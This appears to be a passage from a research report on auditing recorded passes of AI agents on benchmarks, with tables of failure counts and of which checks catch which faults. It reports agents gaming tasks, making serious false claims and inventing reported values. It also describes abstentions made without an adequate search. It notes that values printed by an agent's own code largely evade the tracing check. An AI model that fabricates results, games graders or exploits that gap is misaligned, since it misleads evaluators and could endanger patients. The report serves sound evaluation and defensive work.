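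| Result | Agents' Last Exam, 84 passes | Terminal-Bench, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the new grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the tracing of values | 31 | 19 |
| Made a serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Changed result across runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

These figures don't mean that most of the passes were fraudulent or wrong. An agent that solves a task honestly in only four of five runs fails the last check. Some passes on Agents' Last Exam failed the first check only because the grader couldn't run on the saved files. Excluding those tasks raises the share that cleared all four checks only slightly, to 25.7%.

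Tracing is the check most relevant to an agent that reports numbers from patient records. If the agent reports a potassium of 5.8 and no query returned that value, it may have made the number up. On Agents' Last Exam, tracing flagged two of the models for gaming the task in 63 cases, and the researchers agreed with every flag when they reviewed them. They also planted correct answers in attempts that tracing had cleared. Tracing flagged 36 of 38 when the planted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written the value. An agent that runs `print(5.8)` would probably escape detection, which is a serious gap for agents whose main job is writing code.

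Rerunning each task five times is enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but it gives only a rough idea of how inconsistent. In one set of five runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of 87 tasks. In another set, on 50 of the same tasks, it gave unstable results on 46%.

Re-grading can't detect a wrong reference answer because it uses the same answer. If the misspelt field were still in the Charlson script, an agent that ignored liver disease would pass re-grading too. The audit also needs saved trajectories, a grader that can run again, and enough computing power for the extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench, re-grading and reruns, which don't rely on model judges, were enough to reject 90 of the 104 passes that failed the audit.

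### Which addition catches which fault?

| Addition | Catches or discourages | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched charts | Programs that ignore a detail the charts vary | Faults that none of the charts expose | Building and checking the charts |
| Repeated runs | Unstable results and one-off lucky passes | Mistakes the agent makes every time | Several times the computing |
| Rewards for steps | Stopping before there is enough evidence | Poor habits that still earn the reward | A simulator, and tuning for each task |
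| Process checks | Missing evidence, incomplete searches and skipped reasoning | Errors that the rule or judge doesn't recognize | Writing rules, or running and reviewing a judge |
| Audits of recorded passes | Untraceable answers, false reports and results that don't hold up | Wrong reference answers, and invented values printed by code | Saved trajectories, a working grader and reruns |
| Physician relabelling | Wrong reference answers | Errors in answers that nobody disputes | Physicians' time |
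| Do-nothing baseline | Tasks that an agent can pass without working | Shortcuts that involve some action | Very little |
| Evidence for abstentions | Refusals without an adequate search | Weak evidence that the judge accepts | A judge for each abstention |
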